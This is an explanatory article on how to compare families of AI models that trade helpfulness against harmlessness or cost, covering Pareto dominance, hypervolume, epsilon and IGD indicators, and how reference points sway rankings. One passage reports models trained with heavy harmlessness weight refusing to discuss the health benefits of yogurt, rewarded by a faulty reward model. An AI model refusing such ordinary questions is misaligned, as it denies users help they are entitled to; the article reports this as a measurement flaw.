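# Comparing families of models along a tradeoff frontier

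## Families of models, their objectives and their evaluators

A family of models is a set of AI models, or the settings of one adjustable model, whose members trade one quality against another. For chat assistants, the usual qualities are helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who wants to pay less tax. Advice to evade tax is helpful but harmful, while advice to move to a low-tax country is harmless but useless to most people. For a company that buys answers from commercial models, the usual qualities are quality of answers and price. In both cases, a developer can offer several compromises and let the user choose, so deciding which of two methods is better requires comparing the whole sets of compromises they produce.

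Comparing only the best model from each family requires a weighting of the objectives, but a family is most useful when nobody has settled on a weighting yet. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), a developer who knows the weights before training needs only one policy, the reinforcement-learning word for a trained decision-maker. If the weights are known only after training, or if users would rather look over the options and pick one informally, training has to produce several policies. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) apply this to language models in *Rewarded soups*. They aim for a set of networks because users weigh the objectives differently.

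### Where families come from

The most direct method is multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which uses a separate training run for each set of preference weights. These weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one and represent how much a user cares about each objective. The developer multiplies each objective's score by its weight, adds the results, and uses reinforcement learning to raise the sum, with a penalty if the model drifts far from its starting point. Because each model is trained for its own tradeoff, later methods often treat these runs as the standard to match. But the runs take a lot of compute. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used 101.94 GPU hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model separately for eleven sets of weights. Eleven may also be too few, because a small change in preferences can change the best model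 a lot.

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, cuts the number of training runs to one per objective. Each run produces an expert, and the developer then takes a weighted average of the experts' parameters. For two objectives, the merged parameters are θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, and varying w₁ from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of models from two runs. The method needs the merged model to score at least as well on every objective as the weighted average of the experts' scores. This is not guaranteed, because a neural network's output is not linear in its parameters. Rame and colleagues found that the condition held across their tasks when the experts started from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together. It does not hold for networks trained from scratch. In the compute comparison by Lee and colleagues, the method took 18.53 GPU hours. Its drawback is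 that the intermediate models are never optimised themselves.

A third approach trains one model to read the weights from its prompt. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights as numbers in front of the user's text. MAESTRO, a method from Lee and colleagues, states them in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and needed 8.95 GPU hours. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the MAESTRO model lists deer, ducks and bear when all the weight is on helpfulness. At equal weights it adds advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses. A related method, Rewards-in-Context (RiC), puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model on example responses labelled with their scores. Such a model has infinitely many settings, so the "family" in a plot is the grid of weights the researchers tried.

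Mukherjee and colleagues train five output heads together on one shared model, without preference weights, so that the heads cover different tradeoffs. The user chooses among them after seeing the results.

The last kind of family is a pool of unrelated models at different prices, which can be assembled without training anything. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 flagship models from eight providers on accuracy and cost. A router, a program that picks a model for each query, turns such a pool into one adjustable system. The router can even choose at random. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) points out that randomly sending each query to one of two options, with fixed probabilities, can reach any point on the straight line between their average results, depending on the probabilities.

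### Dominance and the frontier

An objective is a quality the developer wants to maximise, such as helpfulness. A model's objective vector lists its average score on each objective over a set of test prompts. Measures where less is better, such as cost, have a negative sign in the vector, so larger values are always better.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, u dominates v when uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i and uⱼ > vⱼ for at least one objective j. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, explain the idea with a car buyer who cares about price and top speed:

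| Car | Price (euros) | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| VW Beetle | 3,000 | 120 |
| BMW | 50,000 | 210 |
| Lincoln | 60,000 | 130 |
| Ferrari | 100,000 | 232 |

The BMW dominates the Lincoln because it is both cheaper and faster. The BMW and the Beetle are incomparable, meaning neither dominates the other, because each is better on one objective. The frontier, or Pareto front, consists of the members that no other member dominates, which here are the Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari.

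Dominance needs no weights. The buyer can rule out the Lincoln without deciding what a kilometre per hour is worth. But often neither of two options dominates the other, and this becomes more common as the number of objectives grows. If the buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln is back on the frontier. Except in the case of exact ties, adding an objective never removes an option from the frontier, so a comparison on six qualities will tend to leave more models on the frontier than a comparison on two.

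A frontier also depends on which models people have built. Rame and colleagues note that the true frontier is unknown in real applications, because better data or a better algorithm could push it outward. They therefore define the frontier relative to a training procedure and compare methods while holding everything else constant.

### Two small families

In an invented example, two families of models have scores written as (helpfulness, harmlessness). Family A has three members, scoring (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). Family B has two, scoring (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8).

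Picture them on a plot with helpfulness along the bottom and harmlessness up the side, so that the best corner is the top right. Each model dominates whatever lies in the rectangle below it and to its left. From left to right the five points are:

| Family | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Each point is lower than the one to its left, so no point lies in another's rectangle, and no member of either family, A or B, dominates a member of the other. All five points are on the joint frontier, so dominance alone can't determine which family is better.

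Comparing the families' best models on each objective doesn't settle which family is better either. Family A has the most helpful model (0.9 against 0.8 for B's best) and also the most harmless one, by the same margin. But for a user who weighs the two objectives equally, either model in B has an average score of 0.65, while no model in A scores above 0.6.

A frontier member is a supported point if some set of linear preference weights makes it the best choice. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. The middle member of A scores 0.6 for every w, and the other two score 0.2 + 0.7w and 0.9 − 0.7w. The middle member is therefore supported within A, because it has the highest score in the family when w is between 3/7 and 4/7.

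When the families are pooled, the members of B score 0.5 + 0.3w and 0.8 − 0.3w, and the larger of these is always at least 0.65. No weighting now selects (0.6, 0.6), which scores 0.6 under every weighting. That point is still on the frontier because nothing dominates it, but it is now unsupported because it lies below the line joining the two members of B. *ParetoChat* (2026) states the general rule that supported points lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. A search that only maximises weighted sums can miss the unsupported points. Emmerich and Deutz show that on a frontier that curves inward between its ends, such a search finds only the two ends.

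Whether an unsupported model is worth having depends on the user. It is unnecessary for someone whose preferences are a weighted sum; *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) identifies the convex hull as the undominated set for these users. But a user who needs at least 0.6 on both qualities can choose only (0.6, 0.6) from the five models. Choosing between models by coin flip complicates this, because sending half the prompts to each member of B gives an average of (0.65, 0.65), which dominates A's middle model. An average is enough for a monthly budget, but it seems less satisfactory for harmlessness, since half the prompts still go to a model that scores 0.5.

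*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) warns that several conflicting definitions of "supported" are in use, so readers should check which one each paper uses. Zero weights need care because a model that maximises the weighted sum may not be on the frontier. If a user puts no weight on harmlessness, for example, such a model could still have room to become more harmless without getting worse on any other objective.

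### Evaluators

The scores in the example are given, but in practice an evaluator produces scores from a model's outputs. The evaluator can be a human panel, a fixed metric such as the share of correct answers, a reward model or a judge model.

A reward model learns from preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled with the one people preferred. In the standard recipe, set out by He and colleagues, training maximises the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the score, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. This pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. This complicates the use of summaries that measure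 from a baseline, such as hypervolume.

A judge model is a language model that a researcher prompts to grade or compare responses. The researcher does not have to train it and can apply a new criterion by writing a new prompt. Judging accounted for about $500 of the $2,772 that Li and colleagues spent on commercial models. Judge models also make systematic errors, which may be larger at one end of a frontier than at the other.

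Studies of trained families often use the same reward models for training and for test scores. Lee and colleagues write that each objective is "defined operationally by the reward model that scores it". Their "humor" score is the output of a classifier that favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. An axis labelled "harmlessness" likewise shows the output of one reward model. Researchers can check how far that output tracks harmlessness only with a held-out evaluator, one that played no part in training or selecting the models.

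Whether a tradeoff exists at all depends on the evaluator. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way. The harmlessness and helpfulness models did so for about 26% of pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance, so a gain on one objective usually means a loss on the other. For summaries of Reddit posts, the models for summary quality and faithfulness ranked 43.6% of pairs the same way, which is not far from chance. When the researchers replaced the summary-quality model with another, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, and even separate training runs for each weighting produced results that spread out only slightly, leaving hardly any frontier to compare.

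### Models, evaluator and summary

Any comparison of model families has three layers. The models produce outputs, the evaluator turns the outputs into scores, and a summary turns the scores into a number or a ranking. Each layer can fail on its own, and Lee and colleagues provide an example of each failure.

A family of models may perform poorly because of its training setup. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, another method that writes the objective weights into the prompt, and found that its models bunched together whatever the weights. The original researchers had trained a larger model for longer, updating all its parameters, and reported a well-spread front. Lee and colleagues attribute the bunching to their own setup, which seems right and makes their plot weak evidence against the method.

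When stored responses were scored again with held-out reward models, RiC, which had done well under the reward models it was trained on, fell far behind the methods that use reinforcement learning. The rescoring also exposed a fault in one of the training reward models. With most of the weight on harmlessness, models trained on one of the datasets refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals a positive score, while the held-out one gave them a negative score.

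Changing the summary measure can reverse a ranking even when the outputs and scores stay the same. On the Reddit task, the Panacea method ranked last of five by hypervolume but first by the average weighted score that users get at the weights they request. Both calculations are correct, but hypervolume measures the region of score space that a family covers, while the weighted average measures how well each response scores under the weights its user requested.

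## Dominance between sets and what a single score can prove

Hypervolume and the weighted average could disagree about Panacea because each reduces a whole family of models to one number, which loses information. In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) worked out what is lost by asking when one number, or a handful, can establish that one set of compromises is better than another without assuming anything about the user's preferences.

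### From models to families

Answering this requires a definition of "better" for sets. One model weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective. Family X weakly dominates family Y if, for every member of Y, some member of X weakly dominates it. Different members of X can weakly dominate different members of Y. Zitzler and colleagues add three stronger relations. In the table, Y is always family B from the earlier example, {(0.5, 0.8), (0.8, 0.5)}, and every family contains only its own frontier members.

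| Relation | Condition | Example of X |
|---|---|---|
| X weakly dominates Y | For each member of Y, X has one at least as good on every objective | {(0.5, 0.8), (0.8, 0.5)} |
| X is better than Y | X weakly dominates Y, and the two differ | {(0.5, 0.8), (0.8, 0.5), (0.9, 0.2)} |
| X dominates Y | For each member of Y, X has one that dominates it | {(0.5, 0.85), (0.85, 0.5)} |
| X strictly dominates Y | For each member of Y, X has one that is better on every objective | {(0.55, 0.85), (0.85, 0.55)} |

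Each relation implies the ones above it, and none of the examples satisfies the relation below its own.

"Better than" is the relation that matters most in practice. A developer who keeps every old setting and adds one that no old setting matches has improved the family, but the new family does not dominate the old one, because the old settings only tie with themselves. The same can happen with trained families. The single-objective experts that Rewarded Soups averages are also the two ends of a series of separate training runs, so if a study uses the same experts for both methods, neither family can dominate the other, but one can still be better.

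If X is better than Y, then for any model a user would pick from Y, X contains one at least as good on every objective. The user will be at least as satisfied with that model, provided their satisfaction never falls when a score rises. Their preferences don't have to be a weighted sum of the scores.

The drawback is that the relation often cannot rank two families. Two families are incomparable when neither weakly dominates the other, which happens whenever each has a member the other cannot match, as with families A and B. Li, Chen and Yao (2020) warn in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* that this is very likely.

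### Why one number is not enough

A quality indicator is a function that assigns a number to one set of models or to a pair of sets. No single-set indicator can give family X a higher value than family Y exactly when X is better than Y, because incomparable families would then have to tie. Three families of one model each, at (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.7), show why this is impossible. The first is incomparable with both of the others, so all three would have to tie. But (0.5, 0.8) dominates (0.4, 0.7), so it would also need a higher value.

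The theorem of Zitzler and colleagues is much stronger. With two or more objectives that can take any real value, no rule for interpreting any finite number of single-set indicators returns "yes" exactly when X is better than Y.

The proof is a counting argument. The points (t, 1 − t), with t between 0 and 1, form a downward-sloping line on the plot of helpfulness against harmlessness. No point on this line dominates another, so any collection of them is a valid family.

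Suppose two different families on the line have identical values on every indicator. Unless both are single models, one of them has at least two members, including some model z that the other lacks. That family is better than {z} alone, but the other is not, because no other point on the line is at least as good as z on both objectives. The rule uses the same numbers in both comparisons, so it must give the same result, which is wrong in one of them. If the two families are single models x and y, a third point z gives the same contradiction, because {x, z} is better than {x} but not better than {y}.

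So every family on the line must have its own list of k indicator values. There aren't enough lists, because a line has more subsets than points, and there are only as many lists of k real numbers as there are points on a line.

This proof relies on infinite families, but real families are finite. If the number of members is capped, one number can store an entire family. For example, interleaving the digits of (0.62, 0.35) gives 0.6325, and anyone who knows the method can recover both scores from it and check dominance. Zitzler and colleagues give a construction of this kind but consider it of little practical use, since the number does not measure how much better one family is than another.

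Another proven limit applies to indicators where higher means better. Suppose one family should score at least as high as another on every indicator exactly when it weakly dominates the other. This requires at least as many indicators as there are objectives, even if each family contains only one model. A comparison on six qualities would need at least six indicators, which would save nothing over the original scores. The common practice of reporting one number for closeness to the ideal frontier and another for diversity is subject to the same limit.

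### What a compliant indicator allows

An indicator can still give a guarantee in one direction. It is Pareto-compliant if it always gives the better value to a family that is better by dominance. It is weakly compliant if it never gives that family the worse value, though it may give a tie.

If a compliant indicator ranks X above Y, then Y cannot be better than X, because a better Y would have the higher value. So X is either better than Y or incomparable with it, and we can't tell which from the indicator value alone. A paper that reports only a higher value on a compliant indicator has shown that its family is not worse by dominance, but most readers will conclude much more than that.

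Two compliant indicators can rank the same incomparable families differently, as families A and B show. *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* (Emmerich, 2026) proves that the magnitude indicator is compliant. For two objectives measured from (0, 0), magnitude equals 1 + (best helpfulness + best harmlessness)/2 + area/4, where area is the size of the region the family dominates. Magnitude ranks A first, with 2.02 to B's 1.94. Hypervolume, which is also compliant and here is just the area, ranks B first, with 0.55 to A's 0.48. The rankings differ because magnitude gives extra credit for the best score on each objective, where A leads. Both rankings are valid because compliance doesn't constrain how an indicator orders incomparable families.

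Many compliant indicators are now known, so compliance alone is a weak reason for choosing one. In 2020, *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* (Tanabe and Ishibuchi) described hypervolume as the only one known. Magnitude is also compliant, and *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) establishes compliance for a whole class of indicators based on how far a family reaches from a reference point in each direction. Each strictly increasing function applied to those lengths gives a different indicator.

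Compliance is still a useful filter for indicators. Zitzler, Thiele and Bader, in *On Set-Based Multiobjective Optimization*, give a test for it that adds only one model at a time. An indicator is compliant if its value stays the same whenever the family already weakly dominates the new model, and improves otherwise.

The average score of a family's members fails this test. Family B's members average 0.65 over the two objectives. Adding a model at (0.9, 0.2) gives users a new option but lowers the average to about 0.62. Measures of spread fail more badly. A single model scoring (0.9, 0.9) would dominate all five models in A and B but have zero spread. Zitzler and colleagues tabulated 22 single-set indicators or combinations of them, and 13, including the diversity measures, supported no conclusion about dominance in either direction.

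Scores computed separately for each set can occasionally prove dominance. If X's lowest score across all objectives is higher than Y's highest, then X strictly dominates Y. But the families of interest here trade one objective against another, so each usually has a low score on some objective. A's lowest score is 0.2, so this test can only show that A dominates families that score below 0.2 on every objective.

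### Comparing families in pairs

The theorem doesn't apply to an indicator that takes both families as input, because such an indicator doesn't have to compress each family before comparing them. The simplest is coverage, C(X, Y), which is the fraction of Y's members that some member of X weakly dominates. If C(X, Y) = 1, X weakly dominates Y, and if C(Y, X) is also below 1, X is better. When both values are below 1, the families are incomparable. For A and B, coverage is 0 in both directions.

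Coverage doesn't measure how large a difference is. A member of Y that falls short by 0.001 counts the same as one that falls short by 0.5. Coverage also depends on how many settings of an adjustable model the researchers tried and where they placed them, so a denser grid at one end of the frontier can change the result even if the model stays the same.

The additive epsilon indicator measures the size of the gap. It is the smallest amount that, added to every score of every model in X, would make X weakly dominate Y:

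ε(X, Y) = max over y in Y of [ min over x in X of [ max over i of (yᵢ − xᵢ) ] ]

The innermost step finds the objective on which x falls furthest short of y. The middle step picks the member of X for which this shortfall is smallest, and the outer step picks the member of Y for which that smallest shortfall is largest.

ε(A, B) measures how far A is from covering B. A's model at (0.2, 0.9) falls short of B's member (0.5, 0.8) by 0.3 on helpfulness, (0.6, 0.6) by 0.2 on harmlessness, and (0.9, 0.2) by 0.6 on harmlessness. The smallest shortfall is 0.2. B's other member also gives 0.2, by symmetry, so ε(A, B) = 0.2. In the other direction, the closest model in B falls short of each member of A by 0.1, so ε(B, A) = 0.1.

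The signs of the two numbers settle the dominance question:

- If ε(X, Y) ≤ 0, X weakly dominates Y.
- If ε(X, Y) ≤ 0 and ε(Y, X) > 0, X is better than Y.
- If ε(X, Y) < 0, X strictly dominates Y.
- If both are positive, the families are incomparable, as A and B are.

Zitzler and colleagues recommend the epsilon indicator for general statements, either in this additive form or in a multiplicative form that uses a factor instead of a shift. The additive form seems safer for reward-model scores. These scores have no natural zero, so multiplying them by a factor has no clear meaning, while adding a constant to all scores on an objective leaves every shift unchanged.

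Ranking families by smaller shift can produce a cycle, so B's smaller shift does not prove that B is ahead of A. In an example from Zitzler, Thiele and Bader, rescaled here so that larger is better, three families share the model (0.6, 1.0) and differ in one other member. P also has (1.0, 0.2), Q has (0.85, 0.5) and R has (0.75, 0.7).

| Pair | Shifts needed | Smaller shift |
|---|---|---|
| Q and P | Q needs 0.15 to cover P; P needs 0.25 to cover Q | Q |
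| R and Q | R needs 0.10 to cover Q; Q needs 0.15 to cover R | R |
| P and R | P needs 0.15 to cover R; R needs 0.25 to cover P | P |

So Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R. Rankings by coverage can also be intransitive. The size of a shift also depends on units. Stretching the harmlessness scale changes the size, but any strictly increasing rescaling of the axes preserves the sign. For incomparable families, the signs are therefore trustworthy, but using the sizes requires justifying how much a point on each scale should count.

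Pairwise indicators also require more values, 90 instead of 10 when comparing ten families. Researchers can get one value per family by measuring each against a fixed reference set, but then the epsilon indicator is only weakly compliant. Against a reference point of (1, 1), the models (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.7) both need a shift of 0.5, although the first dominates the second.

### Distances to a reference frontier

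Another group of indicators measures how far a family lies from a set of reference points that approximate the best achievable frontier. Lower values are better. Generational distance (GD) is the average distance from each member of the family to its nearest reference point. Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each reference point to the nearest member of the family, so gaps in the family's coverage of the frontier also raise the score.

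Both scores can rank a dominated family first. In an example for GD from Zitzler and colleagues, rescaled so that larger objective values are better, the reference points are (0.9, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.0). The model at (0.8, 0.5) dominates the one at (0.7, 0.1), but its GD is worse (0.510 against 0.316) because the dominated model lies closer to a reference point.

With reference points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the model (0.6, 0.6) dominates (0.5, 0.5) but has a worse IGD, 0.721 against 0.707. This happens because IGD uses straight-line distance. The reference point (1, 0) has zero harmlessness, so a model that becomes more harmless moves away from it on that axis, and the improvement adds to the distance that IGD measures.

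Ishibuchi, Masuda and colleagues (2015), in *Modified Distance Calculation in Generational Distance and Inverted Generational Distance*, fix this by counting only shortfalls. Their distance from a reference point z to a model a is

d⁺(z, a) = √( Σᵢ max(zᵢ − aᵢ, 0)² )

so exceeding the reference on an objective costs nothing. IGD with this distance is called IGD+. In the example, (0.6, 0.6) falls short of each reference point by 0.4 on one objective, while (0.5, 0.5) falls short by 0.5, so IGD+ puts them in the right order.

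IGD+ is weakly compliant for the following reason. If a is at least as good as b on every objective, none of a's shortfalls from a reference point z can be larger than b's, so d⁺(z, a) ≤ d⁺(z, b). If X weakly dominates Y, then for each reference point, the nearest member of Y has a counterpart in X that is at least as close. Averaging over the reference points preserves the inequality. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) traces plain IGD's failure to the first step, because straight-line distance does not always shrink when a score improves.

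IGD can misrank families even when the reference points lie along a good frontier. Another example from Ishibuchi and colleagues, also rescaled, uses five such points: (1, 0), (0.9, 0.4), (0.8, 0.8), (0.4, 0.9) and (0, 1). A narrow family with members at (0.8, 0.6), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.8) dominates a wide family with members at (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). Lower scores are better on both measures, yet IGD is 0.371 for the narrow family and 0.259 for the wide one. IGD+ ranks them correctly, with 0.148 for the narrow family and 0.226 for the wide one. A comparison by IGD could therefore penalise a training method for producing good models that sit close together.

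The change helps GD less. With a reference point at (1, 1), a family containing only (0.8, 0.8) has a modified GD of 0.283. Adding (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) makes the family better but worsens its modified GD to 0.632, because GD averages over members and the new ones are far from the reference point. IGD+ is only weakly compliant because a better family can get the same score as a worse one, as it does here, where both families score 0.283.

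All of these distances need a reference set, and for trained models nobody knows the true frontier. A common solution is to pool the results of all the compared methods and keep the undominated ones. Both *HEMO* (2026) and *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) do this. Each method's value then depends on which others are in the study. When the pool contains only A and B, IGD+ is 0.08 for A and 0.06 for B, so B comes first. If a third family with models at (0.95, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.95) joins the pool, the values become 0.071 for A and 0.086 for B, so A comes first.

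### Preferences and measurement

Dominance cannot determine whether a user should choose A or B. Zitzler and colleagues accept that any statement beyond dominance requires assumptions about preferences, and that the more assumptions it requires, the fewer users it applies to.

Choosing an indicator is partly a choice about which users to serve, even when nobody states it, because each indicator favours some sets of models over others. According to Li, Chen and Yao, IGD favours evenly spread sets, while hypervolume favours "knee" points, the well-balanced compromises on a frontier. Tanabe and Ishibuchi searched for the arrangement of models that gives the best value on each of nine indicators, for eight shapes of three-objective frontier. The best arrangement differed by indicator and by shape, and in many cases it was not an even spread over the whole frontier.

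The proofs also assume that every score is exact. In practice, users choose a model by its estimated scores, which can differ from its true ones. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) accounts for this difference in its version of IGD. An error in a single score can undo dominance between families, because dominance has to hold for every member of the losing family. The family {(0.55, 0.85), (0.85, 0.55)} strictly dominates B, but if the evaluator has overrated the harmlessness of its first model by 0.06, that model's true score is (0.55, 0.79). Neither model in the family is then at least as good as B's model at (0.5, 0.8) on both scores, so the two families are incomparable.

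## Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume is the size of the region of score space that a family dominates. That region has no end on the side of worse scores, so the calculation needs a cut-off. This is the reference point r, a poor score vector that the researcher chooses. For a family X,

HV(X, r) = volume of all score vectors q for which some model x in X has rᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ xᵢ on every objective i

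Each model defines a box with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at the model's own scores. Hypervolume is the total volume the boxes cover, with overlaps counted once. A model that scores below the reference point on any objective adds no volume.

### Sorting and adding rectangles

With two objectives the boxes are rectangles and hypervolume is an area. To compute it, remove the dominated models and sort the rest by helpfulness, lowest first, so that harmlessness falls along the list. If model i scores aᵢ on helpfulness and bᵢ on harmlessness, and a₀ = r₁, then

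HV = Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)(bᵢ − r₂)

This works because between aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ the tallest rectangle belongs to model i. Here is the calculation for families A and B from the reference point (0, 0):

| Family | Model | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| A | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| B | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
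| B | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |

A's total is 0.48 and B's is 0.55.

A model's contribution is the hypervolume that the family would lose without it. A's middle model contributes the rectangle between its two neighbours, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and each end model contributes 0.06. These add up to 0.28, and at least two models cover the remaining 0.20 of A's hypervolume. Contributions depend on which other models are present. In the pooled set of five, (0.6, 0.6) has closer neighbours and contributes only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

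### Strict monotonicity

If family X is better than family Y, X has the larger hypervolume, provided the reference point is worse than every model on every objective. For each member of Y, some member of X is at least as good, so X's region contains all of Y's. X also has a member x that no member of Y matches, so a small box just below x lies in X's region but outside Y's, and this box has positive volume.

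The condition on the reference point matters. If the reference point is (0.2, 0.2), the rectangles for A's end models have zero width or zero height, so A scores 0.16. That is the same score as (0.6, 0.6) alone, even though A is better than that single model.

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, credit this property for the measure's wide acceptance. The property also means that the true frontier has the highest possible hypervolume, so a search can aim for the frontier by maximising one number. Unlike IGD, hypervolume can be computed without knowing or guessing the true frontier. Pang and Ishibuchi (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Benchmarking Experiment Settings for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 ten times each to name a single indicator, and every answer was hypervolume. The explanations in those answers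 were that it measures closeness to the frontier and diversity together, with no mention of compliance.

Testing more settings also raises the score, even when the model is unchanged. Take an adjustable model whose settings lie evenly along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), ends included. Measured from (0, 0), its hypervolume is 0.25 with three settings, 0.375 with five and 0.45 with eleven. Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022), in *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, recommend selecting the same number of solutions from each set before comparing them. They selected greedily, each time adding the solution that raised hypervolume most. On a five-objective test problem, 100 or 210 selected solutions scored almost as high as the full sets of 5,985. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that greedy selection always reaches at least 63% of the hypervolume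 of the best subset of the same size.

### How the reference point can pick the winner

Measured from (−1, −1) instead of (0, 0), A scores 3.28 and B scores 3.15, so the order reverses. Moving the reference point to (−t, −t) adds three pieces to each family's area. One is a strip of width t whose length is the family's best helpfulness, another is a strip of width t whose length is its best harmlessness, and the last is a corner square of area t². A's best scores are both 0.9 and B's are both 0.8, so

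- HV(A) = 0.48 + 1.8t + t²
- HV(B) = 0.55 + 1.6t + t²

B leads by 0.07 at t = 0, and A gains 0.2 on B for each unit of t, so they tie at t = 0.35. After that, A's lead keeps growing. As the reference point moves away from the frontier, hypervolume depends more on the best score on each objective and less on the middle of the frontier.

So if the reference point comes from the models in the study, as is common, adding a weak baseline can change which of two other methods wins. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) uses a typical rule, which takes the worst score on each objective over all the compared frontiers and subtracts a tenth of the range, so that no frontier member falls outside the measured region. With only A and B in the study, scores on each objective run from 0.2 to 0.9, the reference point is (0.13, 0.13), and B has the larger hypervolume, 0.36 to A's 0.26. If the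 researchers add a baseline consisting of a single model at (−1, −1), the reference point moves to (−1.19, −1.19) and A wins by 4.04 to 3.87, even though neither family has changed and every model in both dominates the baseline.

Ignoring dominated models when setting the reference point only partly solves the problem. For example, a very helpful but very harmful baseline at (0.95, −0.8) is undominated, so it still moves the reference point to (0.125, −0.97). A then has the larger hypervolume, 1.12 to 1.10.

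Emmerich mentions a probabilistic interpretation of hypervolume that helps explain the reference point. Suppose each user has a goal, a minimum score on each objective, and the goals are spread evenly over a box whose worst corner is the reference point. If the box contains the whole dominated region, hypervolume divided by the box's volume is the probability that some model in the family meets a random goal. With goals between 0 and 1 on each objective, B satisfies 55% of users and A 48%. With goals between −1 and 1, A satisfies 82% and B 79%. Three quarters of those goals have a negative minimum on at least one objective, which favors a family with specialists at its ends. Choosing a reference point therefore means assuming how low a score users will accept, and a weak baseline is a poor basis for that assumption.

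### Changes of scale

Multiplying one objective's scores and the reference point's coordinate for that objective by the same positive constant multiplies every area by that constant, so the order of the families stays the same. Adding the same constant to both leaves every area unchanged. If the reference point stays fixed while the scores change, the order can change. With the reference point at (−0.4, −0.4), A leads B. Doubling all harmlessness scores without moving the reference point has the same effect on the order as moving it to (−0.4, −0.2) on the original scale, where B leads.

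Rescaling each objective so that the worst model in the study scores 0 and the best scores 1 doesn't remove the dependence on baselines, because a reference point of −0.1 on the new scale is still the worst score minus a tenth of the range.

A nonlinear rescaling can change which family has the larger hypervolume, even when the reference point is rescaled too. Suppose the scores in A and B are reward-model outputs that a researcher has mapped into the range from 0 to 1 with σ. With a reference point of 0.01 on each objective, B's hypervolume is 0.53 and A's is 0.46. Undoing σ turns 0.9 into 2.20, 0.5 into 0 and the reference value 0.01 into −4.60. On this scale, A's hypervolume is 36.5 and B's is 33.9. Undoing σ preserves every dominance relation because σ is strictly increasing. But it stretches differences between extreme scores much more than differences near the middle, and A's end models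 have their advantage at the extremes. A paper that reports hypervolume on transformed rewards may therefore rank methods differently from one that uses the raw rewards.

### Which spacing hypervolume rewards

If a developer can offer only a fixed number of settings, which ones give the highest hypervolume? For two objectives, the answer follows from a balance at each model. Moving a model slightly towards more helpfulness widens its rectangle but lowers its height. At the best position the gain equals the loss, which gives

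bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁ = s(aᵢ) × (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)

where s(aᵢ) is the steepness of the frontier at model i, meaning how much harmlessness one more unit of helpfulness costs there. On a straight frontier the steepness is constant, so the best spacing is even.

The reference point determines whether the set of models with the largest hypervolume includes the two ends of the frontier. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for μ models on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and a reference point (r, r), the set includes both ends when r ≤ −1/(μ − 1). The usual margin of a tenth of the range is therefore just enough for eleven models, while five models would need a margin of a quarter. With the reference point at (0, 0), the best three models have helpfulness 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and a hypervolume of 0.375. Three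 models at 0, 0.5 and 1 have a hypervolume of only 0.25, even though they include the most helpful and the most harmless models available.

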